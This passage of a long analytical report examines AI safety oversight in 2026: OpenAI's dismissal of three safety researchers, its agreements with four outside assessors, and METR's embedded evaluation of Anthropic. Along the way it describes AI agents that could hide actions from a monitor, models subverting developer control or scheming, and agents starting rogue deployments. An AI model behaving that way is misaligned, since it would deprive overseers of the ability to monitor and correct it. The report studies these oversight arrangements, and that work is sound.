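Neither side's statement shows whether Robinson lost anyone's trust by holding two roles. The passages that Mint quotes concern the company's speed and attitude. They do not describe engineers hiding problems from Robinson, or a manager asking for a softer report. Someone who only monitored or only advised could have written the same criticism. Other safety staff have also left OpenAI, and the company dismissed three researchers over their handling of sensitive information, but people leave for many reasons. Those who stay say much less in public, so it is hard to know whether they agree.

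The public heard Robinson's strongest criticism only after the resignation, though Robinson may have said the same things internally for years, and most companies expect employees to keep disagreements inside. Anthropic deals with part of this problem by promising in its policy not to use contracts that would discourage current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. This protects people who speak up from legal trouble, but not from awkwardness at work with the engineers they criticised.

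### Staff who depend on goodwill

Two older interview studies asked people in similar jobs how they got colleagues to listen. For *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organisations who worked on fairness, accountability and related problems in AI. Many relied on their own initiative and on persuading others, because their employers did not reward the work. Organisations often acted only after outside pressure, such as bad press.

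*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on about two dozen interviews with technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development. These workers struggled to get attention when everyone else was concentrating on the next launch. Their companies rewarded measurable results, and ethics was hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they relied on to learn what was going on. Raising a problem could carry serious personal risk, especially for people from marginalised groups.

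Both studies are consistent with the worry that advisers who need their colleagues' goodwill will be careful about criticising them. An adviser whom a product team can stop inviting to meetings has a reason to be selective about objections. But neither study compared advisers with people who also had a formal duty to judge, so they can't show that adding that duty makes the problem worse. It might even help, because a team can't exclude someone whose approval it needs. The interviewees also worked mostly on fairness and ethics, before frontier safety policies gave some of their successors a defined part in launch decisions. No comparable study from 2025 or 2026 seems to exist of safety staff at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

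### Influence through usefulness

Defenders of the dual role can argue that safety teams have influence because they are useful. In March, engineers invite the researcher to a design meeting because the researcher solves problems for them, and the second filter exists as a result. An inspector who first appeared in June could only accept or reject a finished system, at a point when everyone hoped it would be accepted.

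The August Risk Report gives this argument some support, because insiders wrote it and it made their employer look careless. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi began as a sceptic about these reports but came to think that Anthropic was revealing a lot that it didn't have to, "some of it rather alarming". thezvi added the condition that Anthropic was not leaving out the worst, which only people inside the company could check.

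The eleven-month gap was also over by the time Anthropic disclosed it, so the disclosure could embarrass the company but not delay a product. A safety team faces a harder test when its verdict would delay a launch that the chief executive wants. Anthropic accepted a large delay on 30 November 2026, when it paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep pace. But *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in an essay. Because he supported the pause, it is little evidence of whether the safety staff could have obtained one against his wishes.

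OpenAI and Anthropic could make this easier to judge without revealing any secrets. OpenAI could publish how many times its leaders have gone against the Safety Advisory Group's advice. Anthropic already tells its board each quarter about reports of non-compliance, and could publish the number of reports and how many of them it confirmed. A rise in reports could mean that staff were breaking the policy more often or that they had become more willing to report violations. A count of zero would be harder to believe than a positive one at a company with thousands of employees and a policy that changes every few months.

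## OpenAI: four outside assessors and three dismissed researchers

In the summer of 2026, some of OpenAI's safety researchers also helped outsiders investigate the company. By the start of October, OpenAI had dismissed two of them, along with a third safety researcher. Six weeks later, it announced agreements that let four outside organisations work inside the company.

### From a pledge to four agreements

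Outsiders have tested early versions of OpenAI's models since GPT-4, according to OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing*. Two projects in the summer of 2026 gave them more access. One was the six-day investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. In the other, from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to look for flaws in the system that monitors OpenAI's own AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, though only with an escort and on devices that stayed in the building. They found several new flaws, one of which could have let an agent hide hundreds of its actions. OpenAI says it has since patched all the flaws that affected its live safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes.

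On 12 September Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Ten days later OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessments. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) explains that OpenAI wanted time to fix any problems before assessors published them. At the end of the month Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models covertly work against their developers, argued for full access. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

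News of the dismissals broke on 1 October. The three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, published an open letter on 8 October, and OpenAI replied the next day. On 16 November, OpenAI announced the agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

### The dismissals

OpenAI replied that an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It wrote that the breach went beyond what their letter described, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It gave no details, saying that it generally keeps employment matters private. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints the reply in full. Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială* adds that OpenAI accuses the three of passing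 sensitive information to recipients including an outside evaluation group, without following the proper procedure.

Korbak had been METR's main technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI gave the reason for the dismissal only verbally, as "the way I communicated with METR". Nobody told Korbak which conversation had been the problem or when it took place. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," Korbak added. According to Balesni, OpenAI complained that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denies.

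Korbak and Balesni suspect that OpenAI had another motive for dismissing them. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and monitors check it for signs of misbehaviour. Korbak had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor this reasoning, known as *monitorability*, and believes he was dismissed because of the warnings. Balesni was working with people at other companies on a shared commitment to preserve it. Korbak, Wang and Balesni say in their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that Balesni did this in discussion with board members and senior executives, and that he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

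Wang's case seems different. The letter says Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove that access, but the department failed to do so. Wang then accidentally opened a sensitive email and told the executive within minutes.

The two sides disagree most directly about the rules. OpenAI calls its policies clear, whereas the letter says that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was still writing its policies during it. Both could be partly right, because a company can have a clear general rule against sharing secrets without having decided what its contact person may tell an investigator it has invited in.

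OpenAI has not published the policies or an example of a breach, so outsiders cannot say what Korbak told METR, whether it harmed OpenAI, or whether a less outspoken employee would have kept the job. It is also not public who gave the news site The Information a story about less monitorable models, though the three researchers say they did not. Korbak's warnings and contacts with METR both came before the dismissal, so the timing does not show what led to it. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argues that the dismissals show how risky such self-policing is. That may be right, but the known facts would also fit a company enforcing a reasonable rule badly.

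The letter says that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. The three probably still know people at OpenAI, but they have an interest in the claim, and nobody has measured how widespread the fear is. OpenAI replied that its staff debate safety every day. The dismissals could make staff less candid even if OpenAI had good reasons for them. An engineer who knows that two colleagues lost their jobs over contacts with outsiders, but not what they did wrong, can't tell which conversations are safe and may avoid them all. In the model of disclosure described earlier, this increases the harm that people expect to suffer for talking. The letter asks OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which would help whichever side is right about the dismissals.

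### An adviser who is also a source

Korbak had co-written OpenAI's safety strategy and advised the company on safety, while METR did the judging, so Korbak's role was not strictly a dual one. But METR relied on Korbak to explain what it was looking at, which created some of the same tension. METR needed a contact who would volunteer information missing from the documents, but OpenAI had to be able to trust that person with its secrets. Colleagues who told Korbak about a weak safeguard had to wonder whether METR would hear of it.

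The employee also takes a larger risk than the evaluator, because a dispute with OpenAI could end the employee's salary but would end METR's access to only one company. METR could do little to protect Korbak. A written mandate might have protected Korbak if it had listed the subjects open for discussion and named a manager to settle doubtful cases.

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and gives some protection to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which probably describes all three researchers. A developer may not punish them for reporting a concern, or use a contract to stop them, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, one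 that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

For anyone in Korbak's position, the law's weak point is that it doesn't include outside evaluators among the people to whom they may report. As passed in 2025, it lists the state's Attorney General, federal authorities, managers with authority over the employee, and colleagues with the power to investigate or correct the problem. An engineer who reports a dangerous flaw only to METR, even if OpenAI has given METR a desk, therefore probably has no protection under this law, though one who tells a manager may.

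This reverses the legal importance of the two explanations. If OpenAI dismissed Korbak over conversations with METR, SB 53 may not protect him. If it dismissed him for warning managers about monitorability, the law might, though a court could find that a worrying trend is not a specific danger. The letter does not invoke the law. Staff can still go to the Attorney General, Rob Bonta, but that is a more serious step since he sued OpenAI in November. ITPro reports that the state counts the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control".

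### What each assessor will do

OpenAI calls all four organisations assessors, but they have different jobs. Goodfire specialises in *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Its debugging work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which makes it close to advising.

The other three assess claims about safety. Apollo will examine four of OpenAI's claims, which thezvi quotes from the company's announcement: that training did not encourage its models to subvert their developers' control, that strong tests do not elicit such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during use inside the company, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of *reinforcement learning*, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will check whether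 the tests OpenAI runs late in training are good enough to catch deception and similar faults.

| Assessor | What it examines | Length | Access | Main audience | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Four claims that models do not subvert control | Four months, six staff | Selected models, training data, monitoring records, approved employees | OpenAI and the public | Two reports, which OpenAI may redact |
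| METR | Misbehaviour in one large training run | Not stated | Versions of the model saved during the run, transcripts, monitoring records | OpenAI and the public | Yes, after redaction |
| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts, safety documents | OpenAI's board committee and the public | Yes, after redaction, but nothing on internal-only models |
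| Goodfire | Training runs, to find and fix unwanted behaviour | Not stated | Internal models and systems | OpenAI's researchers | Some findings as the work goes on |

One way to avoid self-review is to have Goodfire help debug training runs while the other assessors judge them. The benefit would disappear if OpenAI cited Goodfire's findings as independent evidence for the safety of a model that Goodfire had helped fix.

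Apollo and METR also have some prior involvement with what they are judging. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier joint work with OpenAI, in which Apollo stress-tested training methods meant to stop models from scheming. METR reported flaws in OpenAI's monitoring in the summer and has a preliminary agreement to assess it again. This is a mild problem, because testing a safeguard is different from designing it. It would be more serious if METR had also told OpenAI how to repair the flaws, because METR would then be in the same position as the researcher who suggested the second filter.

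The assessors also depend on OpenAI for access. Transluce accepts no payment for its pilot beyond computing costs, equipment and a workspace, which removes one source of pressure. However, OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and the two organisations hope to run a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. Transluce would then see how test results affect decisions to release a model, which would bear much more directly on whether OpenAI keeps its commitments. The hope of a second assessment gives Transluce some reason to be lenient in the pilot.

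Under its terms, however, Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee, the board committee that can halt a release, and may take complaints about access directly to that committee. This gives the committee a source other than OpenAI's own managers and staff. The public will get less, because Transluce may publish results only for models that OpenAI has released. Many of the dangers that Apollo describes in its case for embedded evaluators arise before release, while a company is using a model internally.

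### Apollo's attestation rule

Suppose an engineer mentions to Apollo that a monitor was switched off for part of a training run. Apollo can check the monitoring records and report any gap it finds without relying on the engineer. If the records are outside the agreed scope or don't settle the matter, Apollo's attestation rule means it can't publish the claim unless OpenAI formally attests to it.

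The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and from honest mistakes by engineers who misremember or know only part of a system. It can also protect OpenAI from accurate remarks that nobody can document. An assessor in another field might quote several anonymous employees who agreed with one another, but Apollo apparently could not publish such accounts without attestation, no matter how many employees gave them.

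The benefit to employees is smaller, because managers will hear of a remark if Apollo asks them to confirm it. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, although UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* notes that Apollo can suggest names. If only three people on that list work on monitoring, a precise question about the monitor suggests that one of them was the source. Apollo could make the source harder to identify by asking about several matters at once, including some that nobody had raised. Employees may also worry more about what their manager learns than about what Apollo publishes, particularly since October.

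Even so, Apollo can use remarks it can't publish to decide where to look, and anything it then finds itself needs no attestation from OpenAI. The rule would therefore suppress little if Apollo had wide access to records, because it would rarely need one. The narrower its access, the more often OpenAI decides whether something an employee said can be published.

Apollo's right to disclose a refused attestation limits this power. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Apollo asks OpenAI to confirm ten statements. OpenAI confirms six, declines three because they would reveal trade secrets, and declines one because it is embarrassing. Without the right to disclose refusals, Apollo could report only the six facts, and readers wouldn't know that anything was missing. With it, Apollo can also report the four refusals and explain how they weaken its conclusions. Readers still can't tell which refusal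 concerns the embarrassing fact, and OpenAI can reasonably say it had good reasons for most of them. But because Apollo can disclose refusals, OpenAI has more reason to confirm an embarrassing fact that isn't secret.

Publishing a refusal improves what the public learns, but it may not make staff any more candid. Everyone at OpenAI learns from it that somebody said something the company would not confirm. Managers who didn't care about the original remark might then wonder who made it.

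The right still improves on the summer's terms. For the pilot review that ended in August, METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report and agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the two organisations could not independently disclose that it had done so. In November, Apollo and Transluce obtained the right to explain how redactions affected their conclusions. Transluce will also publish what access it requested and which requests OpenAI refused.

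### Whether the agreements meet the pledge

Two of the assessors have said the access falls short. Transluce wrote in its announcement that its terms are "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. Apollo called its pilot an ambitious first step, but its head of research, Alex Meinke, later complained that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (4 December 2026). OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's scope was "less expansive" than METR had proposed.

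Critics outside the four organisations go further. In an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio, Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale said that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read Slack, where staff discuss their work. Korbak called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. The week he left, Balesni had asked colleagues why assessors were still bargaining over access that Altman had promised in public. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, objects in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI can set different terms for each assessor.

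The most important criticism comes from thezvi, who points out that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Apollo might find that a model shows no sign of subversion, and METR might find that a training run went well, without either learning whether OpenAI's leaders overruled their Safety Advisory Group before a launch. They would need access to the company's decisions as well as its models to learn that.

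OpenAI says it gives each assessor what their evaluation needs, and that its procedures balance deep access against security, confidentiality and the independence of the work. It told NPR that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. CNA notes that AI companies fear evaluators could carry secrets to competitors. That worry is reasonable when the same few organisations work at several rival developers. The protocols OpenAI published with the agreements include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

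Agreeing on a scope can also produce better answers. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) itself proposes building assessments around specific safety claims that evaluators try to verify or disprove. A team told to look at everything may not examine much of it well. The Hugging Face investigators had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they described as significantly worse than human researchers' judgment.

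But an assessor with a narrow question can still have broad access. Apollo could spend four months on one claim and be free to examine any system or conversation relevant to it. Fixed limits do the most harm when an assessor finds something odd just outside them, and under these agreements OpenAI decides whether the assessor may investigate. Fear of leaks is a reason to supervise that investigation, for instance with escorts and company devices, as OpenAI did in the summer, but it is a weaker reason to stop approved evaluators from hearing what an engineer who isn't on the list wants to tell them.

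## METR at Anthropic: from policy adviser to embedded evaluator

METR also works inside Anthropic, on broader terms than OpenAI has given any assessor. It has dealt with Anthropic for years, partly as an adviser. It also helped invent the kind of safety policy that Anthropic now has to follow, so it may be judging some of its own work.

### An idea that became company policy

Until December 2023, METR was called ARC Evals and was part of the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit. METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its publications, shows that it then became a separate organisation and took its present name. In September 2023, it described "responsible scaling policies", an early form of frontier safety policy in which safeguards grow stronger as models become more capable, and explained why it thought they were promising. Anthropic had published its own policy a week earlier. METR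 says that it "prototyped" the approach and that many developers have since adopted policies built on it.

METR proposed this kind of policy but didn't design Anthropic's filters, so it can judge the filters without judging its own work. David Robinson's work at OpenAI also showed the difference between proposing rules and building safeguards. But METR has a stake in the policies, which could affect its judgment in either direction. It might be lenient with a company because the company's success would show that such policies work, or strict because the company's failures could discredit them.

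METR also tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude, and some people took these tests for audits. After changing its name, METR denied that it had audited the models. It said the tests were informal pilots under confidentiality agreements, and that it had no right or duty to report its findings outside the companies. Nobody had formally agreed that the results would affect a release, and METR never had the final version of GPT-4. This work was closer to advising than to monitoring. METR said its priority was to develop good tests that a government, a company's own staff or another outside group could use. It also worried about making companies appear to have oversight that didn't exist.

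METR was still giving advice in late 2025. That October it published its recommendations to OpenAI about risk experiments on gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, along with what OpenAI did in response. A month later METR (2025) wrote in a progress report that its research on capabilities, risk assessment and monitoring would "feed directly into company risk management" as well as help governments track risks. By then it had also begun to publish assessments of Anthropic's safety arguments.

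### Reviewing Anthropic's reports

METR gave its first verdict in October 2025, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4. It drew on unredacted internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. METR agreed that the risk was low and made recommendations. Anthropic revised the report during the review, so METR's final opinion covered a report that its own comments had helped to improve.

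This is a mild form of self-review, and METR later made it visible. For the equivalent report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February version and then a second version from 3 March, and published both reviews with an appendix on how they differed. A company that fixes a weak argument after a reviewer complains deserves some credit, but readers should also know that the argument was weak to begin with, which they can't learn if the reviewer publishes only its final verdict.

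METR was more critical in May 2026, when it reviewed the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report on automated research. METR (2026) wrote that it did not think the report "adequately supports its conclusion". It objected that Anthropic's survey of 16 staff was too small and its questions too coarse, and that earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it. In an updated review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was acceptable but still found the evidence inadequate.

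The May review is fairly good evidence that METR was still willing to criticise Anthropic publicly after several years of collaboration. It is weaker evidence about what METR would do if it thought a release should not go ahead, because finding fault with a company's argument does the company less harm than rejecting its conclusion.

In the updated review, METR also disclosed that it had received some of the private evidence behind Anthropic's report through other collaborations. This probably made the review better informed, but it also means that what an employee tells METR for one project can influence its judgment in another. An engineer who helps METR improve a test may not expect their comments to be used as evidence for a public verdict, and might say less if they did.

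### What METR left out of its Frontier Risk Report

METR's most detailed account of how its relations with companies affect its work comes from a project covering four of them. From 16 February to 16 March 2026, it studied whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a *rogue deployment*, a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and to private information about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with each on which private facts it could disclose, and then published the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* in May. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them hard to shut down.

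The companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. But METR also wrote that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". It explained that any company could withdraw before approving the use of its private information, without anyone outside knowing. Companies could also remove or anonymise private facts about themselves, and METR mentioned this only when it thought the missing facts mattered a great deal to its conclusions.

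METR attributed several of its choices to its need for "strong working relationships with companies". That need was one reason METR offered the silent exit, and the need also made METR slower to contest redactions. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

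A careful editor would often cut a claim that was both shaky and irrelevant, whoever it embarrassed. Letting a company withdraw silently does more damage, because a company with alarming results had the most reason to leave. All four companies named in the report stayed to the end, but readers can't rule out that a fifth took part and withdrew.

The high bar for contesting redactions is harder to assess. METR assured readers that, except where it said otherwise, no company had removed anything important to its conclusions. But METR decided what counted as important, which it called a subjective judgment, and the same concern for good relations could have influenced that decision.

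METR says it still stands by its claims and conclusions. It deserves some credit for disclosing compromises that outsiders would probably never have discovered. But METR can list the claims it cut more easily than the questions it never thought to press, so readers can't tell from its disclosures how much its judgment had shifted. It recommended that future assessments follow clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and to the public.

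A reader commented beneath the report that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That was probably true in the spring, but in September Amodei promised to host evaluators and named METR as a suitable one, so expelling METR after that would have embarrassed Anthropic. METR still worried about being welcome. METR and Redwood Research said that the risk of deterring companies from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had affected how they drafted, edited and redacted their findings on the Hugging Face break-in.

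### The negotiations and the October terms

Amodei had said in September that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". But in the negotiations that followed, both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October, according to a Reuters story in The Indian Express that cited two people familiar with the talks. To keep trade secrets from rivals, negotiators discussed having employees watch evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

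One of these people said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had changed by 8 October. Anthropic told Reuters that the account of it seeking significant control was not true of all its discussions, and that the evaluators it already knew had control over their own methods, conclusions and publications. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got to know each other.

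A week later Anthropic announced its agreement with METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, another Reuters story, reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly dispute these without revealing the redacted material.

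METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic is developing three levels, and has put SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, in the lowest.

| Level | Access | Right to publish | Known evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | Without approval, but with redactions the evaluator can dispute publicly | None announced |
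| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second level | METR |

SecureBio is starting with a small task, which makes sense for a new evaluator because neither side knows how careful the other will be with secrets. The task is to review the August Risk Report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, an area where Anthropic had just disclosed that its filters were off for eleven months. Outsiders have an obvious interest in an uncensored opinion on that chapter, but SecureBio needs Anthropic's permission to publish one. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freer publication afterwards, a reward it can withhold if it dislikes the review.

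METR's own terms fix several faults it found in the spring pilot. It no longer has to leave out facts merely because they are private, and it can argue in public about redactions. No law requires Anthropic to host METR, so its position still depends on the company's consent. The White House accord on superintelligence, which Anthropic and other companies signed in September, calls for independent evaluation but doesn't specify how it should work. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", even if nobody tells them so.

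It is unclear how far METR keeps the six embedded staff separate from its other work at Anthropic. In October and November 2026, METR published reviews of two sections of the August Risk Report and finished an eleven-week study of the company's research. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, described that study as separate from the embedded evaluation, but METR can use evidence from one project in another, as the May review shows. If METR recommends a change to Anthropic's monitoring in one project and the six later judge the monitoring in another, METR will be reviewing its own advice, even if different people do the work. It could avoid most of this problem by publishing its recommendations to Anthropic, as it did with its recommendations to OpenAI about gpt-oss.

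### Who pays the evaluators

METR depends on Anthropic for access but not for money. Its money comes from donations and, to a small extent, from a contract to help the European Commission's AI Office assess the risk of losing control of AI. It has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. But companies give it free use of their models, which METR calls "significant" and relies on for engineering as well as evaluations. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it could keep operating after a dispute with any one developer.

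METR's conflict-of-interest policy commits it to reducing conflicts where possible and disclosing the rest in its assessments. Personal ties are harder to reduce than financial ones. SE Gyges bases the complaint about METR's social ties partly on METR's own disclosure, in which METR also says it works in a shared research centre that hosts some AI companies' staff. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to stand aside under the rules for accountants, who would generally count as conflicted if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing.

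That may describe accountants' rules correctly, but applying them strictly would leave few qualified people. As with friendly boards, such ties could make Anthropic's staff more willing to talk but METR's staff less willing to act on what they hear, and disclosing the ties does little to prevent that reluctance. Gyges also doubts that METR has enough staff. METR's website lists fewer than 30 technical staff, who also work on other companies' models, but the new money should let it hire more.

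METR is independent of AI companies but not free of all interests. Many of its donors give because they worry about severe risks from AI, and alarming findings might please them more than reassuring ones. In 2025, however, METR agreed that the risk of sabotage was low, which is some evidence that it doesn't simply confirm its donors' fears.

Anthropic's other embedded evaluator is Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. In September Anthropic named it as the first organisation that would work inside the company. Faculty's tasks include evaluating models, attacking them to find weaknesses, and assessing whether they behave as intended. When Reuters reported on the negotiations in October, the two companies were still settling what Faculty could see and how it would report. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, said that evaluators are only useful if people can trust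 their reports, "so independence and transparency are critical".

Faculty does this work as a business, and its parent company, Accenture, is a commercial partner of Anthropic that helps clients use Claude. A harsh report could therefore cost Accenture more than the evaluation is worth. Outsiders who read a favourable report can't know whether Faculty's staff felt pressure from Accenture. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic, so it might meet this standard if "depend" is read narrowly. The standard would be more useful if Anthropic said how much other business it may do with an evaluator's owner.

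More than 200 researchers, including the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter in September calling for evaluators to have independent control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. As Reuters summarises them, none of these demands would prevent an evaluator's parent company from selling other services to the developer. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) supports clear conflict-of-interest policies and argues that evaluators should learn from larger, well-established industries. Financial auditors have the longest experience of selling other services to the firms they audit.

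### The reports of 5 November

On 5 November METR published two reports on how fast Anthropic's research was moving. The pace matters for safety because a developer whose models help build their successors may reach dangerous capabilities before its safeguards are ready. The longer report came from the eleven-week study from 12 August to 29 October. METR had test scores for unreleased models, data on computing power and training, internal surveys, and about 15 interviews with key staff.

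METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR attributed roughly 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research, but that this estimate was very uncertain. In informal Slack polls, staff said the latest model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR gave these polls little weight because people had answered with little thought and one person's gain doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

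In its second report, METR reviewed what Anthropic had told the public in August. It read the public and private versions of the Risk Report, along with other internal data, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to an AP story in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic had written in August that AI made its research significantly faster but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported at the time. The two estimates measure slightly different things, because Anthropic was comparing its research with what it would be without AI, while METR's main figure compares recent progress with earlier progress.

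METR doesn't seem to have been looking for this result. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. In May, METR had criticised Anthropic for overlooking a possibility that METR itself apparently thought unlikely. Six months later, with much better data, it changed its mind and publicly said that Anthropic's report was too reassuring. A monitor that had fully adopted Anthropic's outlook would probably not have done so.

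The finding was awkward for Anthropic because Amodei had called for the industry to slow down. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, also wrote after reading the report that the company seemed already to have crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. But Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may like to hear that a company is improving its products twice as fast as before. McCandlish also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. The November reports therefore don't show what would happen if METR reached a conclusion that Anthropic's leaders rejected and expected to lose money from.

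### Evidence that readers could not see

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. It then told readers that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that as a result "the public must rely on our judgment more than we consider ideal". Under the terms of the study, Anthropic could remove any information that wasn't already public. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed material, say whether its findings depended on that material, and publish its overall conclusions about risk.

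Anthropic also withheld some information from METR itself. The interviews covered topics agreed in advance and excluded especially sensitive ones, and in a few cases the company refused to provide relevant information. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR knew the unreleased models only by codenames different from those used inside the company.

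McCandlish gave two reasons for the redactions. The details of what was driving the acceleration were commercially sensitive, and publishing them risked giving other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said Anthropic was still weighing the decision. The second reason is serious, because a published method for speeding up AI research can't be withdrawn. But it supports the same redactions as Anthropic's commercial interest, so an outsider can't tell which reason was decisive in a doubtful case.

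McCandlish, who defended removing the evidence, is also Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, so he is responsible for approving the kind of report METR had just criticised. This doesn't mean that he was protecting himself, since he had helped to start the study and could have kept METR out altogether. It would still be better for someone with no part in the Risk Reports to settle disputes about what METR may publish.

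Cotra (2026) had described the underlying problem in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, written in a personal capacity. Cotra argued that the science did not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. Two accountants checking a company's figures against agreed rules would usually reach similar answers, but experts on AI risk may disagree about the same facts, so other experts need to see the facts. METR conceded that its November report did not achieve this transparency. Its researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to interpret much of the hidden evidence, and METR had changed its view of what might slow the research several times as more details arrived.

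thezvi would have preferred fewer redactions but thought them worth accepting if they were the price of getting the report at all, and suggested that Congress should demand the full version. A confidential copy for a government body with the expertise to read it would answer both of McCandlish's reasons fairly well, provided that the body could keep secrets. It would also give METR's findings a reader with some power over Anthropic, which the public lacks.

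The study began before the October agreement, so it doesn't test METR's new right to publish. UA.News lists customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture as the only categories that Anthropic can now ask METR to remove. If that list is complete, much of what Anthropic cut from the November report would be hard to fit into it, because facts about how quickly training is improving are not obviously facts about architecture. But Anthropic has also said that it cannot share commercially sensitive information about computing power and training. The scope of the categories will be clearer after the first serious dispute under the new terms.

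### What employees tell METR

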